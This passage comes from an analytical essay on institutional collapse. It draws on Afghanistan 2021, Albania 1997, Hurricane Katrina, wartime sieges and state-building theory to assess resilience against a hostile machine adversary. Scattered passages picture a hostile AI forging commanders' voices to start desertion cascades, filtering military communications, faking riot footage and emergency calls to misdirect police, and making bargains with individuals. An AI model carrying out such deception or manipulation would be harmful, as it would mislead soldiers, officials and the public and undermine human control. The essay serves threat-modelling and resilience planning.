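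The Taliban combined this pressure with offers. Their commanders telephoned officers or sent village elders to say that no help was coming and that the officers could live if they handed over their weapons. A police chief in Wardak province took more than ten such calls before he surrendered in May 2021. In Laghman province, after ten days of talks over seven outposts, at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their equipment and received safe passage to the provincial capital. The Taliban took most districts and provinces through deals like these, and the deals made later offers more believable, although the Taliban didn't always leave people alone after they surrendered.

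Soldiers also reacted to what they thought other units were doing. A former senior official told SIGAR that unpaid police took money from the Taliban to travel home. Nearby army units "panicked", he said, and ran too, because they thought the police had made a deal and the soldiers would be killed. In Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, Taliban fighters used loudspeakers to tell police who were still shooting that their commanders had already surrendered. A resident thought there probably had been a deal and that the police who fought didn't know about it.

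Parts of the American withdrawal agreement with the Taliban were secret, which made such claims easier to believe. The Taliban falsely told commanders that the agreement gave them particular districts. Some Afghans also said that the presidential palace had ordered troops to retreat. SIGAR notes that such orders, real or imagined, did damage because soldiers who wanted to fight felt betrayed.

Civilian officials and police chiefs had stopped obeying before August, though less openly. The last police chief of Wardak told SIGAR that the ministry's strategy was impossible to carry out, "so we had to lie to them". Former ministers and generals said people hid bad news from Ghani because he punished those who brought it. In 2020 his national security adviser had replaced about 100 of the country's 364 district police commanders, often with young officers who had no local ties and couldn't rally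 the population when the Taliban came. Officials who lie to their superiors still draw salaries and answer the phone, so a government can lose much of its control without noticing.

Material shortages are a good explanation for why isolated outposts surrendered, because a soldier without water or bullets will probably give up whatever nearby units do. They explain the final collapse less well. One squadron commander said that he reached Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend it. When Ghani left the next day, anyone who could fly an aircraft fled abroad. The helicopters still worked, but nobody now expected there to be a government. In Helmand, where the government had concentrated its support, the 215th Corps fought on for two more days and stopped only when ordered to.

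The supply problems grew over about eighteen months, but most of Afghanistan fell in ten days. The shortages probably made most soldiers readier to surrender, and news of other surrenders then probably determined how fast the country fell. The American withdrawal contributed to both. VOA reported that SIGAR's 2022 interim study called the decision to withdraw the "single most important factor" in the collapse. The withdrawal removed aircraft and mechanics, and it also led soldiers to expect that the United States, which had rescued Afghan cities in 2015 and 2018, wouldn't do so again.

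Some of the soldiers who seemed to desert may never have existed. Commanders had long put invented names on the payroll and kept the salaries. The last finance minister claimed that at least 80 percent of the 300,000 names on the payroll were such "ghosts". Other former officials denied that ghosts were still a significant problem in the army, since nearly all personnel had registered their fingerprints or other physical data. SIGAR's auditors found many errors in that system and couldn't establish the true number of personnel. Shortly before the end, an official who had believed that 14,000 police were defending Kandahar City reportedly learned that there were 700, so few that they might have lost the city even if none of them deserted.

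The witnesses also had reasons to shift blame. Most of SIGAR's Afghan sources were officials and officers of the fallen government, many of whom disliked Ghani, and the Pentagon and State Department mostly declined to answer questions. A former minister's claim that nobody wanted to die for Ghani could reflect what people secretly thought all along, or what it suited them to say once he had lost. The American government had also found it hard to measure willingness to fight before the collapse. SIGAR concludes that the government overestimated how long the Afghan forces would last because its assessments left out their morale.

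### Albania in 1997

In Albania, soldiers deserted after a series of frauds, without an invading army. The main frauds were pyramid schemes, which pay early investors with the money of later ones and fail when new money runs short. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000) puts their debts to investors at almost half of the country's annual output. Farmers sold their livestock to invest, and two schemes drew more than a million depositors in a few months of 1996, in a country of about three and a half million people. One of the two offered to triple people's money in three months.

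The government was closely associated with the schemes. Several companies donated to the ruling Democratic Party's 1996 election campaign, and that November the prime minister accepted a medal from the largest of them. Many Albanians also thought the party had rigged that year's parliamentary election. So the government had already lost much of its legitimacy when it most needed people to obey.

The first of Albania's pyramid schemes defaulted on 19 November 1996. It and another large scheme declared bankruptcy in January 1997, and riots began, especially in the southern port of Vlore. The government refused to compensate investors from the budget. Jarvis calls this a courageous decision that helped the economy recover, but it gave the rioters little reason to stop.

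Parliament declared a state of emergency on 2 March, after protesters had taken over several southern cities. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *End of a Nation?*, unrest spread to the north and army depots were looted on 11 March. By 13 March, eleven days after the declaration, there was unrest in every major city and foreigners were leaving.

According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, soldiers and police in Albania deserted in 1997, which allowed people to loot the armouries. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997) adds that civilians and criminal groups armed themselves from military and police depots. Estimates of the number of weapons taken run to more than half a million, and about 2,000 people died. Each abandoned depot left the remaining police and soldiers facing more armed civilians with fewer colleagues, which gave them a further reason to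 leave. Desertion of this kind can spread even if nobody is imitating anybody.

Expectations probably mattered more here than in Afghanistan. The army still had ammunition for looters to take, and no enemy was surrounding its bases. But the soldiers also had a common reason to leave. With so many depositors in such a small country, many soldiers or their relatives must have lost savings in the same weeks, and their orders were to confront people with the same grievance. Some of the desertions could therefore have been separate reactions to the same event. The accounts describe what soldiers did but rarely their reasons, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the desertion was a cascade.

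Order returned through politics and outside help. On 9 March President Sali Berisha agreed to a coalition government and early elections. The United Nations Security Council authorised an Italian-led force, and about 7,000 foreign soldiers arrived from April to protect aid deliveries, but they didn't disarm the population. The opposition Socialists won the elections in June and July, Berisha resigned, and the foreign troops left in August. The economy shrank by 7 percent in 1997 and grew by 8 percent in 1998.

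The election probably did as much as the troops to restore order, because it gave people a reason to expect that others would obey the next government. Many of the stolen weapons remained in private hands for years, so people were obeying the state again before it regained its monopoly on force. Anger at the government had caused the collapse, and a new government could calm that anger. An election wouldn't remove a machine enemy, and in a worldwide conflict there might be no foreign troops to send.

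### Forged orders and disputed authority

Nobody has used AI to dissolve an army, but the Taliban's methods suggest how an AI system might try. The Taliban used loudspeakers and telephone calls to persuade commanders one at a time. A machine could call hundreds at once, imitating for each one the voice of a neighbouring commander who says he has given up. Under the threshold model, it could dissolve the army without persuading most soldiers itself, by making the first few desertions look like many.

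The best-known attempt to make soldiers surrender with a fake order failed. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms, and they put a similar message in the channel's news ticker. In the video, Zelensky's face didn't match his neck, and his voice was wrong. He published a video denying it the same day, and there is no record of any unit surrendering because of the fake.

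The Zelensky forgery was poor, and better ones are now much easier to make, but it also faced other obstacles. The Ukrainian government had warned about two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky was alive, free and able to reply over working networks. Soldiers could see that the units around them were still fighting. Most of them also wanted to fight, so even a perfect forgery would have had to overcome their suspicion. The case is good evidence that a single fake is weak against a trusted leader with working communications. It provides little evidence of what would happen if the leader were dead or cut off, or if the troops had not been paid for months.

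A forged order to surrender is easier to doubt than a forged order to pull back to the next town, which sounds more ordinary and resembles real orders that Afghan commanders had received. Forgeries can do harm even when nobody believes them, because soldiers who know that any voice may be fake might refuse to follow genuine orders, including orders to hold a position. The codes and couriers in plans for continuity of government would help soldiers check orders, but a unit under attack may decide for itself before the answer arrives.

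Manipulation can also make people disagree about who has the right to give orders. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the planned runoff. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had shown little support in polls, had come first with about 23 percent of the vote. Intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that used networks of accounts and paid influencers, and suggested that a foreign state was involved.

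The documents didn't show how many votes the campaign had changed. A large part of the case involved fake accounts and paid posts, which don't require advanced AI. Romanian journalists later reported that one of the governing parties had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

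Romania's officials and soldiers went on obeying throughout. President Klaus Iohannis stayed in office beyond the end of his term and resigned in February 2025, as parliament was moving to suspend him. An interim president took over, and the country elected Nicușor Dan in a new vote in May. Many Romanians thought the court had stolen the election, while others thought it had saved democracy, but the army never had to choose between two presidents. The episode shows that suspicion of online manipulation can be enough to cancel an election, the usual way of deciding who is in charge, but not that manipulation can end obedience. A country that had to cancel an election during a war, with its soldiers already unpaid, would be in more danger than Romania was.

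### Silence and unpaid wages

In the threshold model, soldiers react to the desertions they can see, so cutting an army's communications doesn't always weaken it. Afghan troops watched other units surrender in real time on television and social media, and the Taliban posted many pictures of captured buildings on Twitter. A unit that heard nothing might have fought for longer. A complete communications blackout can protect a government from a cascade of desertions, at least while food and ammunition last.

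An attacker that controlled the network could avoid this by blocking orders and letting bad news through. Soldiers would then hear of every surrender, real or invented, but not of the units still holding out. Even without such an attacker, soldiers find silence harder to bear the longer it lasts. The outposts that surrendered in Afghanistan had often waited for help that headquarters had promised. After a week without contact, soldiers have to guess whether headquarters still exists. Kuran's argument suggests that they would also have to guess what their colleagues think, because those colleagues hide their doubts.

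Pay is easier for a machine to attack than loyalty. In Costa Rica in 2022, a ransomware attack left some teachers without their salaries. The teachers could reasonably expect the money later, because the government was plainly still there. The Afghan soldiers had less reason to expect theirs, partly because they had relied on the Americans to make their government pay. The effect of a missed salary can therefore depend on whether people think their employer will survive. In a long blackout, money might be of little use, and a government could keep its staff by feeding them and their families. It would need food stocks near the barracks and offices, and feeding staff could anger hungry neighbours.

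### An enemy that offers no terms

The Taliban made it easy for soldiers to stop fighting. A soldier who surrendered might be spared and given safe passage and 5,000 afghanis for the journey. A hostile AI might offer no such terms, either because it aimed to kill people or because it was indifferent to them. Soldiers might then keep fighting together because surrender would not save them. In the spring of 1945, many German soldiers fought on against the Soviet army partly because they feared its prison camps, while units that could reach the Americans or British often surrendered to them, expecting better treatment.

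But soldiers can also stop fighting without surrendering, by going home, as many Albanians did in 1997. The Afghan troops who fled once the police had made their deal did so because they were afraid of being killed. If machines were attacking cities, soldiers sent to defend a distant power station would have to leave their families unprotected. Having no terms to accept would strengthen a unit that was defending its own town or had nowhere to go, but it could break up a unit far from home faster than an offer of terms would.

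A machine might also make offers to individuals, such as promising an engineer that her children's hospital would keep its electricity if she stayed away from work. At first nobody would have reason to trust it. The Taliban overcame this by keeping enough promises for word to spread, and a machine could do the same with a few towns, whatever it planned to do later. To prevent such deals, a government would have to offer something better, though evidence that the next town was still resisting might be enough.

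Soldiers stationed near their homes would have less reason to flee. The historian Carter Malkasian told SIGAR that some Afghans were willing to fight bravely for their homes and villages but for little beyond them. Local units would probably hold longer, but they might refuse to move when the government needed them elsewhere, and they might start taking orders from the mayor who fed them. The state could lose control of its army while most of the soldiers were still fighting the machines.

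## How the public behaves: panic, looting and mutual aid

When soldiers and police are fighting elsewhere or have gone home, the public has to manage without them. Research on disasters suggests that people then behave much better than many expect, at least in the first days. Many people expect something like Hobbes's war of all against all, and the sociologist Lee Clarke points out that disaster films show people climbing over friends, family and strangers to save themselves. If people really behaved like that, a machine enemy could disable the authorities and the public would destroy what remained of social order.

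### What people do in the first hours

American disaster research began in the late 1940s and early 1950s because the government wanted to know whether people would panic after a nuclear attack. Sociologists such as Charles Fritz and Enrico Quarantelli interviewed survivors of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) reports that by the 1960s such studies had found that panic was not a problem, residents did much of the searching and rescuing themselves, crime fell, and local quarrels stopped for a while. Researchers called these places "therapeutic communities". Fritz argued that this happens because a disaster threatens everyone openly and at once, so status differences matter less and everybody can see what needs doing.

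Whether people panic in a disaster depends partly on what counts as panic. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) found that both the public and specialists use the word widely. Running away from a fire is usually sensible, and sociologists tend to reserve "panic" for flight in which people lose self-control and abandon those around them. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, this usually requires several conditions at once: people think they are about to be trapped, the exits seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. When panic does occur, it involves few people and soon ends. The University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance.

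The 2005 London bombings came close to meeting those conditions. On 7 July four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus, and survivors waited in dark, smoky carriages without knowing whether more explosions would follow. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher collected accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, using newspapers, websites and their own interviews. They found that helping was common and selfish behaviour rare, and that some people took risks for strangers. They thought that the shared danger had led strangers to see themselves as one group. Drury (2025), in *20 years since the London bombings*, recalls being among the commuters whom staff ordered off the trains that morning.

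The London sample is biased, because people who pushed past the wounded have good reason to keep quiet and newspapers favour stories about heroes. Shipping records avoid this problem because they show who lived, regardless of what survivors said. In 2012 the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson published a study of 18 shipwrecks over three centuries, involving more than 15,000 people. Women survived less often than men, and crew more often than passengers. They concluded that "every man for himself" best described how people behaved.

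That is serious counter-evidence, but sailors know where the boats are and men were more likely to be able to swim, so both groups would have survived at somewhat higher rates even if nobody had pushed. Sociologists would also expect panic on a sinking ship, because the way out is closing and there is often nobody to help. Most people in a machine conflict would be at home or at work, with somewhere to go.

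Mawson (2005) also found that mass panic is uncommon and that people mostly help one another. He argued that frightened people mainly try to reach those they know, even if that takes them closer to danger. With the telephones down, parents would probably set out across a city to find their children, and officials who saw the crowded roads might well mistake this for panic.

### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

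Hurricane Katrina reached the American Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, and most of New Orleans flooded when its levees failed. The police lost their headquarters, their emergency call centre and most of their cars. A House of Representatives committee found in *A Failure of Initiative* that hundreds of the city's 1,750 officers had gone missing. Mayor Ray Nagin later testified that 133 had resigned or lost their jobs and that nearly 100 others had been stranded, some on rooftops. The city required its officers to live there, so the flood hit most of them at home. Local forces may be less inclined to desert, but a local disaster can disable them too.

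For several days, then, a large city had very little policing. Nagin told Oprah Winfrey on television that "hundreds of armed gang members" were raping and killing people in the Superdome, a stadium that the city was using as a shelter. The police chief told her that babies were being raped there. The House committee compared such reports with the evidence:

| Report at the time | What officials later found |
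|---|---|
| Gangs murdering people in the Superdome | Six deaths, none of them from crime |
| 30 to 40 bodies in a freezer at the Convention Center | Four bodies in the whole building |
| People shooting at rescue helicopters | No bullet holes in any helicopter; trapped people had fired into the air to attract rescuers |
| Armed crowds | 13 weapons among 19,000 people searched as they left the Convention Center |

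The rumours delayed help. Lorry drivers carrying water, food and medicine refused to enter the city without a military escort, and escorting them took soldiers away from relief work. On 31 August, a thousand federal emergency workers turned back because of the supposed danger. Some people in less damaged districts stayed at home because they feared looters. Inside the Superdome, evacuees heard the stories on their radios and grew more anxious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Katrina Takes a Toll on Truth, News Accuracy*, a National Guard spokesman, Major Ed Bush, stood on a pickup truck with a megaphone and tried to correct the rumours, but he had little information himself.

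Within three days of Hurricane Katrina, the governor and the mayor ordered police to leave search and rescue and go after lawbreakers. Tierney and colleagues argue that this order directly affected the survival chances of people still stranded, though they don't estimate how many deaths it caused. At the Convention Center, a thousand military police went in prepared for a fight and met no resistance. They searched hundreds of evacuees like suspects, then sent them back inside to wait for buses. *The Prison City of New Orleans* (2012), a study of the legal system's response, similarly finds that for the first two weeks decision-makers treated rescue and aid as part of the law-and-order problem.

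There was also real looting. State police told the House committee that it was mostly confined to the area around Canal Street and had ended by 30 August. People took food, water and clothing. They also took televisions, but abandoned many of them a few blocks away because they had no way to carry them further. A sheriff in a neighbouring parish had his officers break into stores for supplies and apologised to the owners afterwards. In one Mississippi county, most security problems disappeared once officials could hand out food, ice and water.

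No one knows how much crime there was overall. The police had lost their records, and a victim would have had trouble finding an officer. Captain Jeff Winn of the New Orleans police said he had seen muzzle flashes at the Convention Center and a body with puncture wounds. He thought crimes had gone unreported because the witnesses left on buses. Tierney and colleagues, writing a few months later, also found no solid data on looting. So the evidence refutes the best-known stories but doesn't show that the city was peaceful.

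Some of the best-documented violence came from the police. On 4 September, officers drove to the Danziger Bridge after a radio call that police nearby had come under fire, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NOPD Officer Sentenced in Connection with Shootings on Danziger Bridge*. They shot at a group of unarmed people, killing 17-year-old James Brissette and wounding four others. Minutes later, an officer fatally shot Ronald Madison, a 40-year-old man with severe mental disabilities, in the back as he ran away. Officers arrested his brother Lance for attempting to kill police, and he spent three weeks in jail.

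Witnesses at the trial testified that a supervisor took a gun from his home, claimed to have found it at the bridge and invented witnesses (U.S. Department of Justice, *New Orleans Police Officers Convicted of Civil Rights Violations*). The jury convicted five officers in 2011, but a judge set the verdict aside two years later because of misconduct by prosecutors, including anonymous online comments about the case (Los Angeles Times, *5 former New Orleans police officers plead guilty*, 2016). All five then pleaded guilty and received sentences of three to twelve years (U.S. Department of Justice, *Five Former New Orleans Police Officers Plead Guilty and are Sentenced*).

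### Elite panic

*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) proposes three connections between people in power and panic: elites fear that the public will panic, they cause panic, and they panic themselves. Others have since used "elite panic" for cases in which officials' fear of the public causes the harm.

New Orleans had examples of at least the first two. Officials moved police away from rescue work because they feared the crowd, and the mayor and the police chief frightened people with stories they hadn't checked. The Danziger Bridge shootings are harder to classify, because the officers were not an elite and were responding to a call about gunfire. Days of talk about armed gangs may have made them readier to shoot, but the court records don't establish that. Fear doesn't explain the planted gun and invented witnesses, which were deliberately dishonest.

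Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is easy to overuse because any bad decision can look like panic afterwards. Concern about order also had some basis. The House committee thought the absence of police had made lawlessness worse in some places. Army paratroopers had a calming effect when they arrived on 3 September, according to the city's director of homeland security, but they would probably have calmed people more if they had brought buses.

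In a machine conflict, officials would have to decide early how far to trust the public. The players in RAND's exercise disagreed about whether civilians should be allowed to destroy dangerous machines. A government that expected panic might withhold warnings or shut down mobile networks, leaving people to rely on rumour. The rumours in New Orleans spread by word of mouth and broadcast, with no enemy behind them. An AI system could add emergency calls from invented victims and convincing fake footage of riots. It would need to persuade only the officials who decide where to send the police, not the public.

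### When looting does happen

New York lost power for about a day in both 1977 and 2003. In July 1977, looters and arsonists damaged about 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with more than 1,000 fires, and police arrested nearly 3,800 people. In August 2003, police reported about 850 arrests overnight, fewer than on an ordinary summer day. Looting was also limited in November 1965, when a blackout began in the evening rush hour.

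Darkness and silent alarms alone therefore can't explain the looting. By 1977 the city had nearly gone bankrupt and laid off thousands of police officers, and unemployment was high in the districts where most of the looting happened. The power failed at about half past nine in the evening, when most shopkeepers had gone home. In 2003 it failed soon after four in the afternoon, which gave owners time to lock up and police time to get into position. The city also had far less crime than in 1977. The two blackouts differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most.

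Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter, who studied the 1977 looting, wrote that experienced criminals started it, teenagers followed, and residents who would not normally have stolen anything joined last. This pattern fits Granovetter's threshold model. It suggests that the first hour matters a great deal, because the later groups may never join in if the first group is small or finds shopkeepers standing in their doorways.

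Sociologists distinguish looting in riots from looting after disasters. Tierney and colleagues write that rioters loot openly, in groups and with their neighbours' approval. After disasters, looting is rare, secretive and widely condemned, and signs threatening to shoot looters mostly show how strongly a community disapproves. The Albanians who emptied the armouries in 1997, in revolt against their government, were rioters in this sense.

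But a disaster can turn into something like a riot. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, there was mass looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix but not in the other places the storm badly damaged. Quarantelli investigated the difference and found that the hurricane had destroyed most buildings on St Croix, the government had almost stopped functioning, and nobody knew when help would come. The island also had a high crime rate and long-standing resentments over class and race. A machine attack could destroy buildings, disable the government and leave people unsure when help would come in any country, but crime and resentment would depend on the country.

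### Months of bombing and hunger

Most of the disasters in this research were short, and the society around them still worked. After Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans received 4,200 National Guard military police in three days, nearly three times its own police force, and tens of thousands of other helpers came from across the country. People who expect help within a week can share their water with less fear of running out. Evidence about longer crises comes mainly from war.

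After Germany's defeat, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed 3,711 German civilians. The bombing had made them tired, fearful and pessimistic, and they had lost faith in victory and in their leaders. But the survey concluded that "they continued to work efficiently as long as the physical means of production remained". Heavier bombing did not lower morale in proportion. In Japan, 64 percent of those interviewed said that before the surrender they had reached a point where they felt unable to go on with the war, though most had gone on anyway.

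This is good evidence that a population under prolonged attack need not turn on itself. It is weaker evidence of solidarity, because Germans who stayed away from work or spoke of defeat risked prison or death, and people were still receiving wages and rations. The survey attributed much of the endurance to the police state. British civilians also kept working through the Blitz under a far milder government, but Britain maintained its food supply and was never occupied.

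The siege of Leningrad, from September 1941 to January 1944, shows what prolonged hunger does. For five weeks in the first winter, the daily ration for office workers, dependants and children was 125 grams of bread, much of it made from substitutes. Common estimates of the death toll range from 800,000 to a million. People stole bread and ration cards, and losing a card could mean death. The police arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism, most of whom had eaten people who were already dead.

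Even so, the city didn't rise against its rulers or break up into gangs. Factories and offices kept people together because they had canteens, and in early 1942 youth brigades went from flat to flat, bringing water and firewood to people who were too weak to leave their beds. The historian Sergey Yarov used diaries and letters to show that starving people felt able to help fewer and fewer others, until often they helped only their family, and sometimes not all of them. Secret policing, the German army outside the city and hunger itself all discouraged revolt. In a wartime experiment at the University of Minnesota, 36 healthy volunteers lived on about half their usual food for six months and became withdrawn, irritable and obsessed with eating.

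A starving public may be too weak and apathetic to riot, which a government could mistake for calm. During the siege, the Leningrad authorities could still hand out small rations, so people had a reason to obey whoever issued the ration cards. If machines had destroyed the records and warehouses, people would have lost that reason to obey. No well-documented case shows how people in a modern city behave after months with no food and nobody in charge of distributing it.

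### Disasters with someone to blame

In the 1990s, the sociologist William Freudenburg described "corrosive communities", the opposite of therapeutic ones. He found that after pollution or an industrial accident, residents often argue for years about how bad the damage is, who caused it and who deserves compensation. One reason is that people can start rebuilding once a flood recedes, but they cannot see exactly where a poison has spread or tell when the danger is over. Freudenburg also stressed "recreancy", his word for the failure of institutions to do a job that everybody relies on them to do. People let down in this way find it hard to believe later official assurances, for example that the water is safe.

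Steven Picou and his colleagues studied the fishing town of Cordova, Alaska, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil nearby in 1989. Some residents earned good money from Exxon's clean-up while others refused to work for the company, and the two groups resented each other. The litigation lasted until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the punitive damages to about a tenth of the original award. Picou, Brent Marshall and Duane Gill found in 2004 that residents involved in the lawsuits reported more stress and more damage to the community. The people who had lost most were also more likely to sue, so the lawsuits may not have caused all of the extra stress.

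Quarantelli, among others, doubted that disasters divide neatly into natural and technological ones. Katrina was both, since a storm overwhelmed levees and floodwalls that engineers had built. Having someone to blame doesn't always divide people. Londoners knew within days that bombers were responsible, yet strangers had helped one another on the trains. The effect seems to depend on whether the culprits are outsiders or belong to institutions that people rely on. The bombers were dead and had few defenders, while Exxon was still paying wages in Cordova. A corrosive community is unhappy and distrustful, but seldom violent.

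A hostile AI might unite people at first, as the bombs united passengers on the trains, because it would be an enemy that nobody had to live with. But people would have built it, and survivors would want to know which company made it, who ignored warnings, and why the government bought the robots. Some survivors would have worked for that company, or would still depend on machines that their neighbours wanted to smash. The damage might also resemble contamination, because nobody could see whether a device was infected or a record altered. Officials who declared the network clean would be asking people to trust the institutions that had failed them.

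The evidence from Cordova suggests paying compensation quickly, without making each victim prove a case in court. Settling who was responsible would be harder during the war. An early inquiry might stop the public from blaming every engineer, but if it named the company whose staff best understood the machines, the government could lose the people it most needed.

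## Why a long war strengthens some states and breaks others

If most people keep working under attack, their government can still tax and recruit them, but it may not be able to do so for years. Some states have come out of long wars with better tax offices, bigger armies and more loyal citizens, while others went bankrupt or disappeared. Researchers have tried to explain the difference mainly with evidence from Europe, Africa and Latin America.

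### How war built European states

The American sociologist Charles Tilly summed up the usual explanation in the line "war made the state, and the state made war". *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes European kings and lords who fought to hold off rivals and built states without intending to. An army needs men, food, weapons and pay. To supply these year after year, a ruler had to tax or borrow, and regular taxes required collectors, accountants, courts and police. Local lords with their own soldiers stood in the way, so he disarmed them or bought them off. He ended up with an administration that could directly govern villages his predecessors had ruled only through those lords.

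Tilly describes a "ratchet effect", in which a state's revenue and spending jump during a war and never fall back to their old level afterwards. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income.

Where ordinary people resisted taxes and conscription hard enough, rulers made concessions, such as guaranteed rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, that limited what later rulers could do. Borrowing to pay for an army can also lose a government its supporters. In the seventeenth century, the French crown's failure to pay interest on its Paris bonds helped turn the city's wealthier citizens against it in the Fronde, a series of civil wars. By 1715 war had driven the crown's debt to about 3 billion francs, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue.

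Tilly acknowledged that his essay offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". A bigger problem is that the theory describes the states that survived. By Tilly's own estimate, the great majority of European states failed, and stronger neighbours took over their land. War may have strengthened France and Prussia, but it's hard to say that it strengthened the typical state that went to war.

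### African states that nobody invaded

In *War and the State in Africa* (1990), the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst asks what happens to states that never go through such a war. He argues that war raises revenue partly because it forces rulers to impose unpopular taxes they would otherwise put off. He cites a study of English state finances that found six big jumps in revenue between 1688 and 1815, each at the start of a war. War also raises revenue because people accept higher taxes when they think their survival is at stake, since a partial defence is useless. Finally, war makes people feel more like a nation, because the enemy is attacking them as one.

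Most African states became independent without a war and then faced no serious invader. In 1963 the Organisation of African Unity declared any change to the colonial borders illegitimate, and governments mostly respected this. When Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979, it removed the dictator Idi Amin but left the country independent. So a government that could barely tax its own provinces could last for decades, whereas in seventeenth-century Europe a neighbour would probably have conquered it. Herbst expected that some of these states would stay permanently weak. Somalia's central government collapsed the year after he published, and no neighbour annexed the country.

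Later research suggests that war is less essential to building a tax system. *Fiscal State in Africa*, a study of a century of tax data, finds that African states' ability to raise revenue grew strongly during the waves of democratisation in the 1960s and 2000s. It also grew during the two world wars, when there was too little trade to tax and colonial governments had to find money elsewhere. In the decade after 1945, when aid and loans were available, governments invested little in tax collection. This suggests that a state builds its tax system when war or something else leaves it without an easier source of money.

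### Latin American wars that left debts

Latin American states fought one another in the nineteenth century, and most came out weak. In *Blood and Debt*, the sociologist Miguel Centeno compared eleven countries and concluded that the order of events matters. European rulers had some authority, and ties to the groups whose money they needed, before the expensive wars began, whereas in Latin America the wars came first. How a government responded to war also depended on how well organised it was, which social groups supported it, and whether it could get money from abroad.

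The size of the war matters too. According to Stuenkel's (2016) review, Centeno's later book, also called *Blood and Debt*, distinguishes total wars, which let a government centralise power and change its relationship with its citizens, from limited wars. Latin America mostly had limited wars, which were expensive enough to put governments in debt but not threatening enough to make the rich accept new taxes.

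More recent work disputes part of this. Cambridge University Press' *Beyond Colonialism* (2025) notes that half the states in these wars had defaulted on their debts or were under naval blockade, so they can't all have relied on foreign loans and customs duties. Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*, using data up to 1913, finds that conflict between states either left tariff revenue and loans unchanged or reduced them. Currencies lost value instead, which works as a tax on anyone holding money. Coups and civil wars were twice as likely when a country was involved in a war abroad.

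According to research published by Cambridge University Press, states grow stronger while they mobilise, but whether they win matters most in the long run. On this account, winners keep growing stronger because victory makes the wartime taxes and alliances look justified, while defeat discredits the same measures and can leave a state weak for decades. Chile, for example, won the War of the Pacific in 1883 and became one of the region's strongest states, while Paraguay lost a large part of its population in its defeat in a war that ended in 1870. But Chile also gained nitrate deposits that later supplied about half of its government's revenue, so the legitimacy that came with victory was not the only source of its later strength. Stronger states are also more likely to win in the first place, which may explain part of the difference between winners and losers.

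Somalia fits this explanation quite well. Barre invaded Ethiopia in 1977, lost the following year, and spent the rest of his rule fighting Somalis who wanted him gone.

### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine is the best modern test, because Russia's full-scale invasion threatened the state's existence and the war has been long and expensive. Ukraine also met Centeno's conditions when the invasion began. It had a working tax service, and reforms after 2014 had given town councils more money and responsibilities, so people were already dealing with local authorities.

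Ukraine's government began by cutting taxes. In the spring of 2022 it let many firms pay a simple 2 percent tax on turnover and suspended import duties, to help businesses survive and keep goods coming in. The economy shrank by almost 29 percent that year. The central bank covered part of the budget gap by creating 400 billion hryvnias, and prices rose by more than a quarter, much as they had in the Latin American cases.

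Ukraine then started to rebuild its revenue. It brought back import duties within months and ended the 2 percent tax in August 2023. In December 2024 it raised the "military levy" on most people's incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent. It had introduced that levy as a temporary measure in 2014, after Russia's first attack. Central tax receipts fell from roughly 1.1 trillion hryvnias in 2021 to about 950 billion in 2022, then passed 1.2 trillion in 2023. But prices had risen by about a third since 2021, so the 2023 receipts bought almost a fifth less than those of 2021.

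Ukraine's military spending absorbed all of its tax revenue in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which estimated the spending at $64.7 billion, or 34 percent of the economy. Foreign governments and lenders paid for most of the rest of the budget, including pensions, teachers' wages and hospitals. Their grants and loans to the budget came to about $32 billion in 2022, a little over $40 billion in each of the next two years, and more than $50 billion in 2025. In December 2025, European Union leaders agreed to lend another €90 billion for 2026 and 2027.

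With this money, the state kept working better than most people expected in February 2022. Pensions arrived, trains ran, and some children in Kharkiv had lessons in metro stations. Some services got worse, particularly electricity, because Russian strikes had destroyed about half of the country's generating capacity by mid-2024. A cyberattack that year also disabled the justice ministry's registers for weeks.

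There was also bargaining of the kind Tilly described. On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence. People protested in several cities despite martial law, and the European Union objected. Parliament reversed the change nine days later. Citizens who pay for a war and fight in it have some power over their government, as do the foreigners who lend it money.

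The war has also strained obedience in Ukraine. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that trust in President Zelensky fell from 90 percent in May 2022 to 52 percent in December 2024, before recovering somewhat. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. The Afghan army dissolved in days, but these absences built up over years, probably because Ukrainian soldiers could see that the state and most of its army were still there.

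Ukraine's experience supports the idea that a long war can strengthen a state, but with large qualifications. Nobody knows how much of the new tax system will last after the war ends. Ukraine also relied on aid from countries that weren't under attack. Without it, the government would have had to print far more money, cut pensions or accept defeat, and any of these could have ended the loyalty that kept the tax offices working.

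### Tainter's falling returns

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a reason why even a successful state might eventually fail. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, laws and layers of management that all require resources. The first additions bring large benefits because people start with the easy solutions. Later ones take more resources and achieve less, until the society spends most of its effort on maintaining what it already has. It then has no reserve for the next invasion or drought, and some of its members may be better off if it collapses.

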